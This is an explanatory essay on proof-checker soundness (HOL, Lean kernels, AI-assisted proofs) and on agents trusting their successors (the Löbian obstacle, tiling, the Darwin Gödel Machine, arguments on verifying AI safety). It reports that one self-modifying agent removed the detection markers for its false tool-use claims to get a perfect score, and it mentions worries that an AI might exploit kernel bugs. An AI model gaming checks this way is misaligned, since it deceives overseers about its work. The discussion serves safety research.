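Isabelle/HOL also allows overloading, in which one constant has different definitions for different types. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that this could lead to a contradiction. A user could declare a truth value *c* without defining it, define a type whose elements are "true" and *c*, and then define *c* as "this type has more than one element". If *c* is true, the type has one element, so *c* is false. If *c* is false, the type has two elements, so *c* is true. Isabelle's test for circular definitions missed this because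 it did not track dependencies that pass through types. In 2020 Johannes Åman Pohjola and Arve Gengelbach, building on the work of Kumar and colleagues, proved in HOL4 that HOL with overloading is consistent as long as definitions are not circular in this way.

In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. CakeML has a verified compiler, so Candle's soundness proof extends to the machine code. The final theorem is that every fact the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic.

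| Work | What the proof covers | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison | inference rules without definitions | the extra axiom, for full HOL; the hand-written model matches the code |
| Kumar and colleagues | inference rules, definitions, kernel functions in CakeML | a universe of sets with infinity; correct compilation and protection of the kernel |
| Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach | the logic with overloading | a universe of sets with infinity; Isabelle's code matches the logic |
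| Candle | the whole program, as machine code | a universe of sets with infinity; the computer behaves as its formal model predicts |

All four also assume that the proof assistant checked the proof correctly. The assumptions about code shrink from the top of the table to the bottom, until only the computer itself has to be trusted, but the assumption about sets stays. Better engineering cannot remove it, because without an assumption like it, HOL would prove its own consistency.

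### How strong Lean's logic is

Much AI-written mathematics now relies on Lean, whose logic assumes more than HOL does. In his 2019 master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, Mario Carneiro modelled Lean's infinite hierarchy of universes with inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets built in fewer than that many stages satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that one exists, because it would then prove its own consistency.

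Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC is consistent together with the axioms "there are at least *n* inaccessible cardinals" for every natural number *n*. Any one Lean proof mentions only finitely many universes and so needs only finitely many of these axioms. Lean can construct models of ZFC with any given finite number of inaccessible cardinals, so no weaker assumption of this kind would be enough. Set theorists regard the assumption as mild, and nobody has found a contradiction in it.

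### Bugs in Lean's kernel

A logic can be consistent while the program that implements it accepts a proof of 0 = 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel replaces certain complicated type definitions with simpler ones before checking them. This replacement removed parameters that a definition mentioned but never used, so the kernel never checked them. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

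Lean can export a proof to a file so that other programs can check it. One of them, nanoda, is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the false disproof. An unrelated bug, which Bailey's project had just fixed, made that version accept the part of the proof that Lean's kernel skipped.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, used the case to criticise this design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Isabelle keeps its kernel small and does not need to store proofs. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and he thought rechecking did not justify storing huge proofs. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had helped to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is stronger evidence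 for independent kernels than the Collatz case is against them, because the Collatz error needed two different bugs to get past both programs. But the new bugs were found by a deliberate search, so we can't infer from them how often a second kernel catches an error in ordinary use.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that very few such bugs had turned up in Lean until that year, when powerful AI models became good at finding them. Some users worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner writes that he has not seen an AI agent attempt this unless someone asked it to.

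### Lean kernels that come with a proof

In October 2026 Lean began to include kernels with consistency proofs. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote the first of these, con-leche, and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof follows Carneiro's construction to show that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so no such collection can include a proof of "false".

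The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent, for the same reason that Harrison needed an extra axiom. If con-leche accepts every valid Lean proof, then proving that it never accepts a proof of a contradiction also proves that Lean's logic is consistent. If Lean's logic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency without an extra assumption.

Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the old kernel could in principle have led it to certify a faulty new one. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code is also unverified. To reduce the risk of a compiler bug, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the result, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug would now have to exist in both languages' compilers to affect both programs.

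Carneiro has been verifying another kernel, lean4lean, for several years. It follows the official kernel closely and had the Collatz bug too. In August, the proof did not yet cover the kind of definition involved in the bug, but de Moura expected that completing it would have exposed the mistake. By December, according to Breitner, there were rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

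### Three kinds of trust in a 17-million-line proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). But in December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no human yet fully understood the proof, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize.

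Anyone who accepts the result without understanding the proof relies on the logic, the checking programs and the formal statement of the hypothesis.

**The logic.** A Lean proof can use extra axioms, and a false one could prove anything. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. If Lean's logic is consistent with them, the hypothesis is true, whether or not inaccessible cardinals exist. This is because the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, and a consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves no false Π1 sentences. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that it holds exactly when, for every whole number *n* ≥ 1,

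σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · log(Hₙ),

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of *n* and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Lean's logic is strong enough to prove Lagarias's theorem, so with Alpöge's proof it also proves this inequality for every *n*.

The library was written for version 4.33.1 of the proof checker Lean, and compiling without errors in that version does not guarantee that its proofs are correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that version marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a fault in how Lean extracts part of a string. The fault was outside the kernel, so even a perfect kernel would not have helped someone who relied on Lean's display.

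The more convincing checks used an exported file of about 62 gigabytes, which contains the proof but no code that could interfere with a checker. According to Sutherland, nanoda accepted the file after 28 minutes and con-leche after just over three minutes. An older version of con-leche, bundled with Lean, had given no verdict because it did not support one of the types in the proof. Lean4lean and the official kernel accepted all 175,187 modules of the library one at a time. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that con-ron and several other independent checkers also accepted the exported proof. A false proof would have had to exploit a different bug in almost every program, and it would also have had to pass con-leche, whose algorithm has been proved to have no such bug.

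None of these programs can check whether the theorem proved is the one mathematicians care about. Alpöge's library proves the hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, in a few lines: if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The definition excludes *s* = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. Two tools confirmed that the library proves exactly this statement, and experts had examined the definition before the proof existed.

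Mathematicians still have to judge whether the definition is right, but they don't have to read the 17 million lines to do so. They can disagree about whether a definition is right. In September, OpenAI announced a Lean-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, the proof also passed independent checkers, but mathematicians were still debating whether it answered the original question.

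## Agents that must trust their successors' proofs

The people who decided whether to rely on the verified kernel con-leche could accept assumptions that Lean's logic cannot prove. An AI system that rewrites its own code would have to make such decisions itself. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor that works the same way. They found that Löb's theorem blocks the obvious argument for approving it.

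### Why an agent cannot approve its own copy

Suppose the archive's assistant, A, is such an agent. It reasons in a theory T, which contains PA and correctly describes the archive. Let Safe(b) be the sentence "action *b* never leads to the deletion of a record under hold". A takes an action *b* only after proving Safe(b) in T.

One possible action is to install a successor, B, and hand the archive over to it. B searches for derivations faster, but it has the same theory and the same rule. A can read B's program but cannot predict B's actions one by one, since there would be little point in building B if it could. A therefore needs a general argument, for every action *b*:

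1. If B takes *b*, then □Safe(b). (from B's program)
2. If □Safe(b), then Safe(b). (needed)
3. If B takes *b*, then Safe(b). (from 1 and 2)

T can prove line 1, because it only describes how B works. Line 2 is the reflection principle that whatever B proves safe is safe, and B's proofs are in T. Suppose T could prove line 2 as a single statement about all actions. T can also prove that if it proves "every action is safe", then it proves Safe(b) for each *b*. Together, these would let T prove "if T proves that every action is safe, then every action is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe. If even one possible action would delete a held record, a sound T cannot prove that every action is safe, so it cannot prove line 2.

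If B takes every action that it can prove safe, line 3 implies line 2, so a cleverer argument would not help. A could not approve B even if B were an exact copy of A, so the failure does not depend on B being faster. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure the Löbian obstacle.

A's designers don't face this obstacle. They accept T's axioms as true, so they can infer that an agent with this rule takes only safe actions. They were willing to switch A on because of this reasoning, but A cannot apply it to B.

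### A weaker theory for each successor

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA with the description of the archive, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ all the reflection principles for Tₙ. If A uses T₃ and B uses T₂, line 2 becomes "if T₂ proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)", which follows from the axioms of T₃. A can therefore approve B. B can approve a successor that uses T₁, and that successor can approve one that uses T₀. The agent with T₀ can approve only agents with still weaker theories, such as a finite list of PA's axioms, and this sequence of weaker theories also ends.

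The successors can also prove fewer theorems. T₁ proves Goodstein's theorem for all starting numbers at once, but PA does not. If an action's safety depended on that theorem, A could take the action but its later successors could not.

Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the chain of successors. An agent whose theory combines all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can approve a successor with any Tₙ, but once it picks a particular *n*, the chain has *n* steps left. With theories indexed by larger ordinals, the chain still ends because ordinals cannot descend forever, which is also why Gentzen's proof works.

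Reversing the order to avoid this leads to inconsistency. In an endless series of theories S₀, S₁, S₂, …, each theory would include the reflection principles for the next. The theories differ only in their numbering, so S₀ can prove that any derivation in S₀ becomes a derivation in S₁ if every index is raised by 1. Because S₀ has reflection for S₁, it also gets reflection for itself, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

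Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the series by having Sₙ trust Sₙ₊₁ only if the number *n* does not code a derivation of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, PA can confirm this for each *n* by calculation, so every agent can approve the next. PA cannot confirm it for all *n* at once, which blocks the step that raises every index. Every agent can still prove whatever PA proves. However, S₀ can prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition always held, and concludes that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is in fact consistent, S₀ is a consistent theory that proves something false, like U, the theory that adds ¬Con(PA) to PA. Few people would want an AI system to reason from a false mathematical statement to trust its successor.

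### A guarantee for an unknown number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. It adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for some natural number, and an axiom for each formula φ:

if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

This is a reflection principle that loses 1 each time an agent uses it. Let Safe(b, n) mean that *b* leads to no deletion of a held record in the next *n* steps, including steps taken by successors. Each agent must prove Safe(b, κ) before it takes *b*. A can now argue as follows, assuming that κ is greater than 0:

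1. If B takes *b*, the theory proves Safe(b, κ). (from B's program)
2. So B's actions are safe for κ − 1 steps. (from 1, by the new axiom)
3. Installing B takes one step, which deletes nothing. So installing B is safe for κ steps. (from 2)

If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. A has proved exactly what its rule requires, and B can approve its own successor in the same way.

The theory is also consistent, because its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction. When κ is 0, the axioms are true because the new ones hold trivially. If the axioms are true when κ is *n*, so is everything the theory proves, which makes the new axioms true when κ is *n* + 1.

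Someone outside the system can conclude that the agents are safe for any number of steps, but the agents themselves cannot, because their theory does not even prove that κ is greater than 0. A cannot show, for instance, that installing B is safe for the next ten steps. It is also unclear what it would mean for an agent to care about a period whose length it knows nothing about.

### Model polymorphism in HOL4

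*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a related idea in a working theorem prover. It starts with a single use of reflection, in which HOL4 can prove "if HOL proves φ, then φ" assuming a sufficiently large inaccessible cardinal exists, since this provides a model in which everything HOL proves is true. The paper's tool automatically shows that φ means the same inside the model as outside it.

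This works for only one generation, because the proof of φ cannot use the assumption about the cardinal. Assuming *n* + 1 inaccessible cardinals, one inside the next, lets HOL4 accept proofs that assume *n* of them, so the theories again get weaker with each generation.

Model polymorphism makes the number of cardinals a variable. Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let L(t) mean that there are *t* nested inaccessible cardinals, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version *v*, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. The system installs *v* only if it receives a HOL proof of

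for every *t*, L(t) → Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's tool proves that if such a proof exists, then

for every *t*, L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

If L(t + 1) holds, then by this result every version that the initial version, v₀, might install is safe for *t* updates. Installing that version is one more update, so v₀ is safe for *t* + 1 updates if it behaves safely until its first replacement. The extra cardinal needed to trust the proof matches the extra update, so v₀ meets the same requirement that it imposes on *v*. A later version can keep the replacement mechanism or change it, because its proof can use the same argument.

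Concluding that v₀ is safe however many updates follow requires assuming L(t) for every *t*. ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal is more than strong enough for this. A Mahlo cardinal is an inaccessible cardinal that, among other things, has as many inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size. Set theorists often study this assumption, but it goes well beyond ZFC, and an agent that relied on it would have to accept it without proof. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection principles and left a working self-modifying system for later.

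### Letting an agent act on what it could prove

Another approach changes the agent's rule for acting. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, notes that the obstacle arises even when the second agent only proves theorems. Suppose an assistant that never makes mistakes reports that it has proved Safe(b). A then knows □Safe(b) but must still check the derivation line by line before taking *b*. A derivation could also be too long to write out, even when A has a short proof that one exists.

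The designers could also let □Safe(b) license *b*, but T might prove only "Safe(b) or □Safe(b)", without proving either half. Ignoring every □ when deciding what to license would be far worse. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Dropping "PA proves" from both halves gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which says that PA is inconsistent.

The following self-referential rule fails worse, because it permits every action. Let OK(b) be a sentence equivalent to "Safe(b) or □OK(b)", and let A take any action for which it can prove OK(b). T proves □OK(b) → OK(b) directly from the definition, so by Löb's theorem it proves OK(b) for every action, including deleting the whole archive. These proofs don't establish Safe(b), although the rule looks harmless because one expects every chain of proofs to end there.

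Weaver's solution adds a predicate, "assertible", which stands for having a perfect justification. If φ holds, then φ is assertible. The axioms are also assertible, and so is whatever follows from assertible sentences by the rules of inference. The system can then prove that everything it proves is assertible. Weaver also lets an agent act on "φ is assertible" whenever it could act on φ. If A knows □Safe(b), it can therefore infer that Safe(b) is assertible and take *b*. The same reasoning covers "Safe(b) or □Safe(b)".

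The system affirms its own soundness only in a restricted sense because it has no axiom "if φ is assertible, then φ". Adding one would make it inconsistent. Consider a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible":

1. Suppose L. Then L is assertible, because whatever holds is assertible. But L implies that it is not. So L is false.
2. By the extra axiom, if L were assertible, it would be true. So L is not assertible.
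3. That is what L says, so L is true, which contradicts line 1.

For similar reasons, the system cannot assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

Weaver proves that if the underlying theory is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency is not enough, because when the underlying theory is the consistent theory U, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. An agent that acts on assertible sentences could justify any action from that. The designers must therefore establish the theory's soundness by other means, since the system proves the same statement about itself whether or not the theory is sound.

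Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder, because A must approve all the successor's judgements in advance. Weaver's construction gives each agent a number κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each 1 larger than the next, and requires the goal to be assertible to that depth ("assertible that it is assertible that …"). Any finite number of these conditions on the numbers can be met together, so the system is consistent if the underlying theory is. But natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so only non-standard numbers meet all the conditions. Weaver doubts that the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pose it, has any standard solution.

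### Trusting future beliefs instead of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proof, so some researchers have replaced proof with degrees of belief. In 2013 Paul Christiano and three colleagues showed that one can consistently assign probabilities to sentences that mention those probabilities. Under their reflection principle, if the probability P(φ) of a sentence φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between *a* and *b*".

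A sentence Q equivalent to "P(Q) is less than 1/2" shows how this avoids a contradiction. If P(Q) were below 1/2, P would be certain of that and so of Q, making P(Q) equal to 1. If P(Q) were above 1/2, P would be certain that Q is false, making P(Q) equal to 0. So P(Q) is exactly 1/2. This is consistent because P is certain only that P(Q) lies in any given interval around 1/2, not that it is exactly 1/2. The proof shows only that such probabilities exist, not how an agent should use them to choose a successor, and no program can compute them.

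In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found an algorithm they call logical induction. Each day it prices bets on sentences, where a bet on φ pays 1 if φ is true, and these prices serve as probabilities. The prices must not let any trader with a polynomial-time strategy make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Two of their theorems concern self-trust. In both, Pₙ(φ) is the probability of φ on day *n*, and *f* is a computable function.

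- **Belief in finite consistency.** If T is consistent, then Pₙ(Con(T, f(n))) approaches 1 as *n* grows, where Con(T, m) means that T has no derivation of a contradiction with *m* symbols or fewer.
- **Self-trust.** If f(n) is later than day *n*, then for large *n*, the probability of φ on day *n*, given that its probability on day f(n) will be above *p*, is roughly at least *p*. The exact theorem replaces "above *p*" with a gradual threshold, because a sharp one would allow sentences like Q to cause trouble.

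The function *f* can grow very fast, so the program comes to assign a high probability to T having no contradiction up to lengths far beyond any it could check. This probability rises because bets on finding a contradiction keep losing. But the probability of Con(T), which covers derivations of every length, stays below 1 forever because T does not prove Con(T).

The self-trust theorem is the probabilistic counterpart of line 2. An agent that expects its later self to be 99% sure that an action is safe can itself be about 99% sure. But the theorem holds only in the limit and does not establish when the agent's trust in its later beliefs becomes reliable. The published algorithm is also far too slow to use. And trusting its future beliefs does not by itself give an agent a reason to trust its future choices, which also depend on its goals and how it makes decisions.

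### Dropping knowledge of one's own beliefs

Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) looks for the obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to describe rational agents. Most of these logics include positive introspection, the principle that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. This principle plays the same role as condition D3 in the proof of Löb's theorem. Löb's theorem then applies to an agent that can also consider self-referential sentences. But the standard logic of belief has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this axiom, so by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction, and the logic is inconsistent.

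Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics omit positive introspection, so an agent can believe that an action is safe without believing that it believes this. Such an agent can still know that whatever it knows is true. The designers of an agent like A, whose beliefs are the theorems of T, can't omit positive introspection, because T proves D3.

Avoiding Löb's theorem is also not enough to make the logic of knowledge consistent. In 1963 Richard Montague found a contradiction that does not use positive introspection. It uses a sentence D equivalent to "the agent does not know D". Both of Ahrenbach's logics include the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. If the agent knew D, D would therefore be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know D, which proves D. But the logics also have a rule that the agent knows every theorem, so the agent knows D, which is a contradiction.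 Ahrenbach argues that a realistic logic must allow self-referential sentences, but allowing D makes both logics inconsistent. The argument does not apply to belief alone, since the agent's beliefs need not be true.

### When an agent has no reason to change itself

A property of an agent *tiles* if the agent has no motive to change it, so that it repeats from one version to the next like a pattern on a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies tiling in agents that maximise expected utility. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for these agents because they don't need proofs. In the paper's definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

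Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which means they choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. In one version, UDT 1.1, an agent chooses a single policy that covers its responses to all possible observations. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is fair, meaning that only outward behaviour affects utility. Every policy that involves self-modification then has the same expected utility as some policy that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

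Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, since an agent that has already made every decision does not need to trust its later self. A capable agent has to leave some thinking for later, and its earlier versions cannot predict what it will conclude. UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased before the second. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red now and earn only $5. UDT 1.0 tiles if such problems never arise, but assuming that they never do is close to assuming that the agent trusts its own decisions.

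They therefore try narrower assumptions. One, which they call faith in joint argmax, is roughly that the agent expects at least as much from its later self doing whatever is best as from any particular action it could name now. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes this assumption and shows that if the agent's expectation is off by some amount ε, no self-modification looks better by more than ε. Trust becomes complete only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, at a rate that holds for all the modifications it might make.

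Demski and colleagues describe their tiling theorems as sketches. The theorems also do not show that an agent is safe. An agent with a harmful goal could satisfy every assumption and keep that goal, so designers would still need a separate argument that the first version is safe.

### Replacing the proof with a test

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. If the benefit depends on proofs that the rewritten machine has not yet found, the machine seems to need the same kind of reflection principle as A.

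The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, drops the proof requirement. It keeps an archive of coding agents that all use a fixed language model. In each round it picks an agent, has it rewrite its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. The best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

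Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that recent self-improving systems generally use benchmarks or statistical estimates in place of the Gödel machine's proofs. They argue that sustained self-improvement requires introspection, meaning the ability to simulate one's own operation and the changes one is considering. Using a theorem of Kleene's about programs that can refer to their own code, they show that programs with this ability exist, but they find no evidence that current language models have it in full. Introspection would not remove the Löbian obstacle, however. A already has complete descriptions of B and of itself, but it cannot prove that B's proofs lead to true conclusions.

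Testing avoids the obstacle because it makes no claim about untested situations, so it gives much less assurance than a proof. A proof of "this program never deletes a held record" covers every situation that T describes. If a program passes N independent tests, one can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3/N of the time in similar situations. Small risks also add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one in 1,000 independent rewrites is 63%.

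An agent can also learn to pass a test without achieving the test's purpose. In one experiment, Jenny Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One agent removed the markers that the researchers' program used to detect these false claims, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. A proof can also go wrong if its description of the archive is mistaken, but that mistake is in a fixed set of assumptions that people can inspect.

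### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Critics disputed the importance of the Löbian obstacle as soon as MIRI began to publicise it. In an online discussion in 2013, a machine-learning researcher who had worked on verification argued that similar theoretical limits rarely stop anyone in practice. No procedure can verify every program, but engineers routinely verify useful programs by writing them to be easy to verify. An agent could likewise build only successors it knows how to analyse. For example, it could sort a successor's possible states into finitely many groups, allow for every move between groups that might be possible, and check the resulting finite system completely. People also predict their own behaviour fairly well without proving that their reasoning is sound.

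A defender of MIRI's work replied that the obstacle is that A cannot use the argument "B acts only on proofs, so B is safe", although A's designers used the same argument to justify A. The defender distinguished this from undecidability and from the complaint that some safe successors lack a proof of safety. Existing methods follow a program's code in detail, which works for B. But if B builds C, and each version designs the next, A cannot examine the millionth version in advance. It would need the general principle that each version approves only safe successors. The defender also doubted that ordinary human judgement is reliable enough for so many changes. Keeping the total risk below 1% over a billion rewrites would require an average risk of about 1 in 100 billion per rewrite.

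The defender was right about the logic, because a method for analysing particular programs does not supply the missing reflection principle. But the obstacle affects only agents that must prove their successors safe in absolute terms, and developers have not built their self-improving systems that way. The critic's doubt about the obstacle's relevance is therefore stronger than the comparison with undecidability.

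A weaker requirement can also avoid the obstacle. The theorem prover Milawa can replace its proof checker if it receives a proof that everything the new checker accepts was already provable under the old one. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from proving this, because the proof only compares the two checkers and doesn't have to show that either proves only truths. Similarly, A could approve a version of itself with a faster sorting routine by proving that the old version could have justified anything the new one will do. The successor can be much faster, but it can never go beyond what the original theory proves, and it inherits any unsoundness in that theory.

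Designers could instead keep one part of the system fixed and let everything else change. Fallenstein and Kumar describe a replacement mechanism that requires a proof that the new version will be safe until the next replacement, and checks that the new version leaves the mechanism unchanged. People then have to establish only once, from outside the system, that the mechanism's proof checker is sound and that its logic proves only truths. Weaver similarly suggests letting the machine rewrite the parts that search for proofs but not the parts that act on them.

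A fixed checker is enough unless the system needs to improve it or adopt a stronger logic, but the checker must be correct from the start. If nobody could change the checker, a bug like the one in Lean's kernel that let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture would be permanent, and every later version of the system would rely on the faulty checker. If people can repair the checker, they must also decide when to trust a repair.

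## Whether the theorems make AI safety unverifiable

The Löbian obstacle affects only agents that must prove their successors safe. Four papers that appeared between December 2025 and June 2026 draw much broader conclusions from similar theorems. They argue that no general AI system can be verified while it keeps changing, that no set of guardrails is complete, that no verifier can certify all compliant behaviour, and that no agent can work out how far ahead it can predict. Their theorems are mostly sound, but they concern all programs or all statements, whereas a developer wants to know about one system.

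### Rice's theorem

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the broadest argument. It starts from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

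"Never returns 'delete' for a record under hold" is such a property. Suppose a checker could decide it for every program. Given any program M, we can write a program N that runs M and, if M halts, returns "delete" for every record. If M runs forever, N returns nothing and never breaks the rule. N therefore has the property exactly when M runs forever, so the checker could be used to decide whether any program halts, which no program can do. The general proof works the same way.

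The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A general AI system can carry out any computation.
2. Its safety depends on what it does, so safety is a property of the kind Rice's theorem covers.
3. No algorithm decides such a property for every program.
4. Any theory that can describe such a system contains PA. If it is consistent, some true statements about safety have no proof in it.

It follows that no verifier can always be right, give an answer for every system and run in a reasonable time all at once. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this and further results about self-modification that general intelligence and certifiable safety are in permanent tension.

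The first conclusion is correct, but the second doesn't follow from it. A developer needs a proof about one system, not a method that works for every program, and can design that system so that a proof exists.

### A program that is easy to prove safe

Here is a version of the record-keeping assistant:

```
def respond(request, hold):
    plan = model(request)
    if plan == "delete" and not hold:
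        return "delete"
    return "keep"
```

The function `model` can be any computation, including one that never finishes, but it can only return a plan. The program never returns "delete" for a held record, because only one line returns "delete" and the program reaches that line only when `hold` is false. That one sentence is a complete proof, even though Premises 1 and 2 both apply to this program.

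Engineers call a check like this a shield. Gumbau Mezquita describes shielding and other forms of containment as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. The sacrifice here is very small. If `model` never plans to delete a held record, the check never changes the answer. So even when nobody can prove a safe program safe, adding the check produces a program that gives the same answers and is easy to prove safe.

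This works for any rule if a machine can check each answer against it and every situation has some permitted answer to fall back on. R1 and R2 as first written fail the second condition because of their situational conflict.

The proof also doesn't show that the assistant is useful. A check can block a forbidden answer more easily than it can supply a required one. For example, if `model` misreads a request or never finishes, the assistant fails to delete a record it should have deleted.

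### A program that is safe only if a theory is consistent

Premise 4 is also true, and a short program illustrates it. Let `codes_contradiction(n)` test whether the number *n* codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in the theory T:

```
def respond_to_number(n):
    if codes_contradiction(n):
        return "delete all records"
    return "keep"
```

This program always halts, and it is safe for every *n* exactly when T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T with enough arithmetic does not prove that the program is safe for every *n*, although it proves safety for each *n* separately. A stronger theory may prove safety for every *n*, as ZFC does when T is PA.

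A verifier that relies on T will therefore reject at least one safe program. But nobody has a practical reason to write this program, and without the `if` line and the line below it, it would give the same answers and be easy to prove safe in T. Incompleteness guarantees that some true statement has no proof in T, but the statement a developer cares about may still have one.

### Finite machines, self-modification and supervisors

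Gumbau Mezquita argues that the finiteness of real computers does not fully avoid the problem. He attributes the idea that it does to Melo and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 to restrict AI systems to finite machines that always halt. He accepts that an exhaustive search can then settle whether one fixed machine is safe, but points out that the search can take impractically long. He adds that, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite machines.

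The theorem rules out a method that works for every statement, but a particular statement about all finite structures can still have a short proof. For example, the proof that no finite set of actions satisfies V1 to V3 takes only a few lines. The result about long searches concerns the worst case, as Gumbau Mezquita notes.

His theorem about self-modification uses a computable rule Φ that turns each program into its successor. It assumes that:

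- programs that compute the same thing have successors that compute the same thing;
- a program that never returns anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor;
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ leaves its status as safe or unsafe unchanged. The proof is short. "Φ leaves its status unchanged" is itself a property of what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, so Rice's theorem applies. In his example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ produces a successor that answers only the input 0. (The second assumption excludes rules such as R2, which a program obeys by doing nothing, but a similar proof covers them.)

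A system's behaviour could keep changing forever and still be certified safe. Suppose each version of `respond` may replace `model` with anything, as long as it leaves the other lines alone. The same one-sentence proof would cover every version. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe, but the theorem assumes that Φ makes some safe program unsafe, and a designer would look for a rule that never does. Even if Φ does so for some programs, it may be easy to decide whether it does so for the versions that one system actually goes through.

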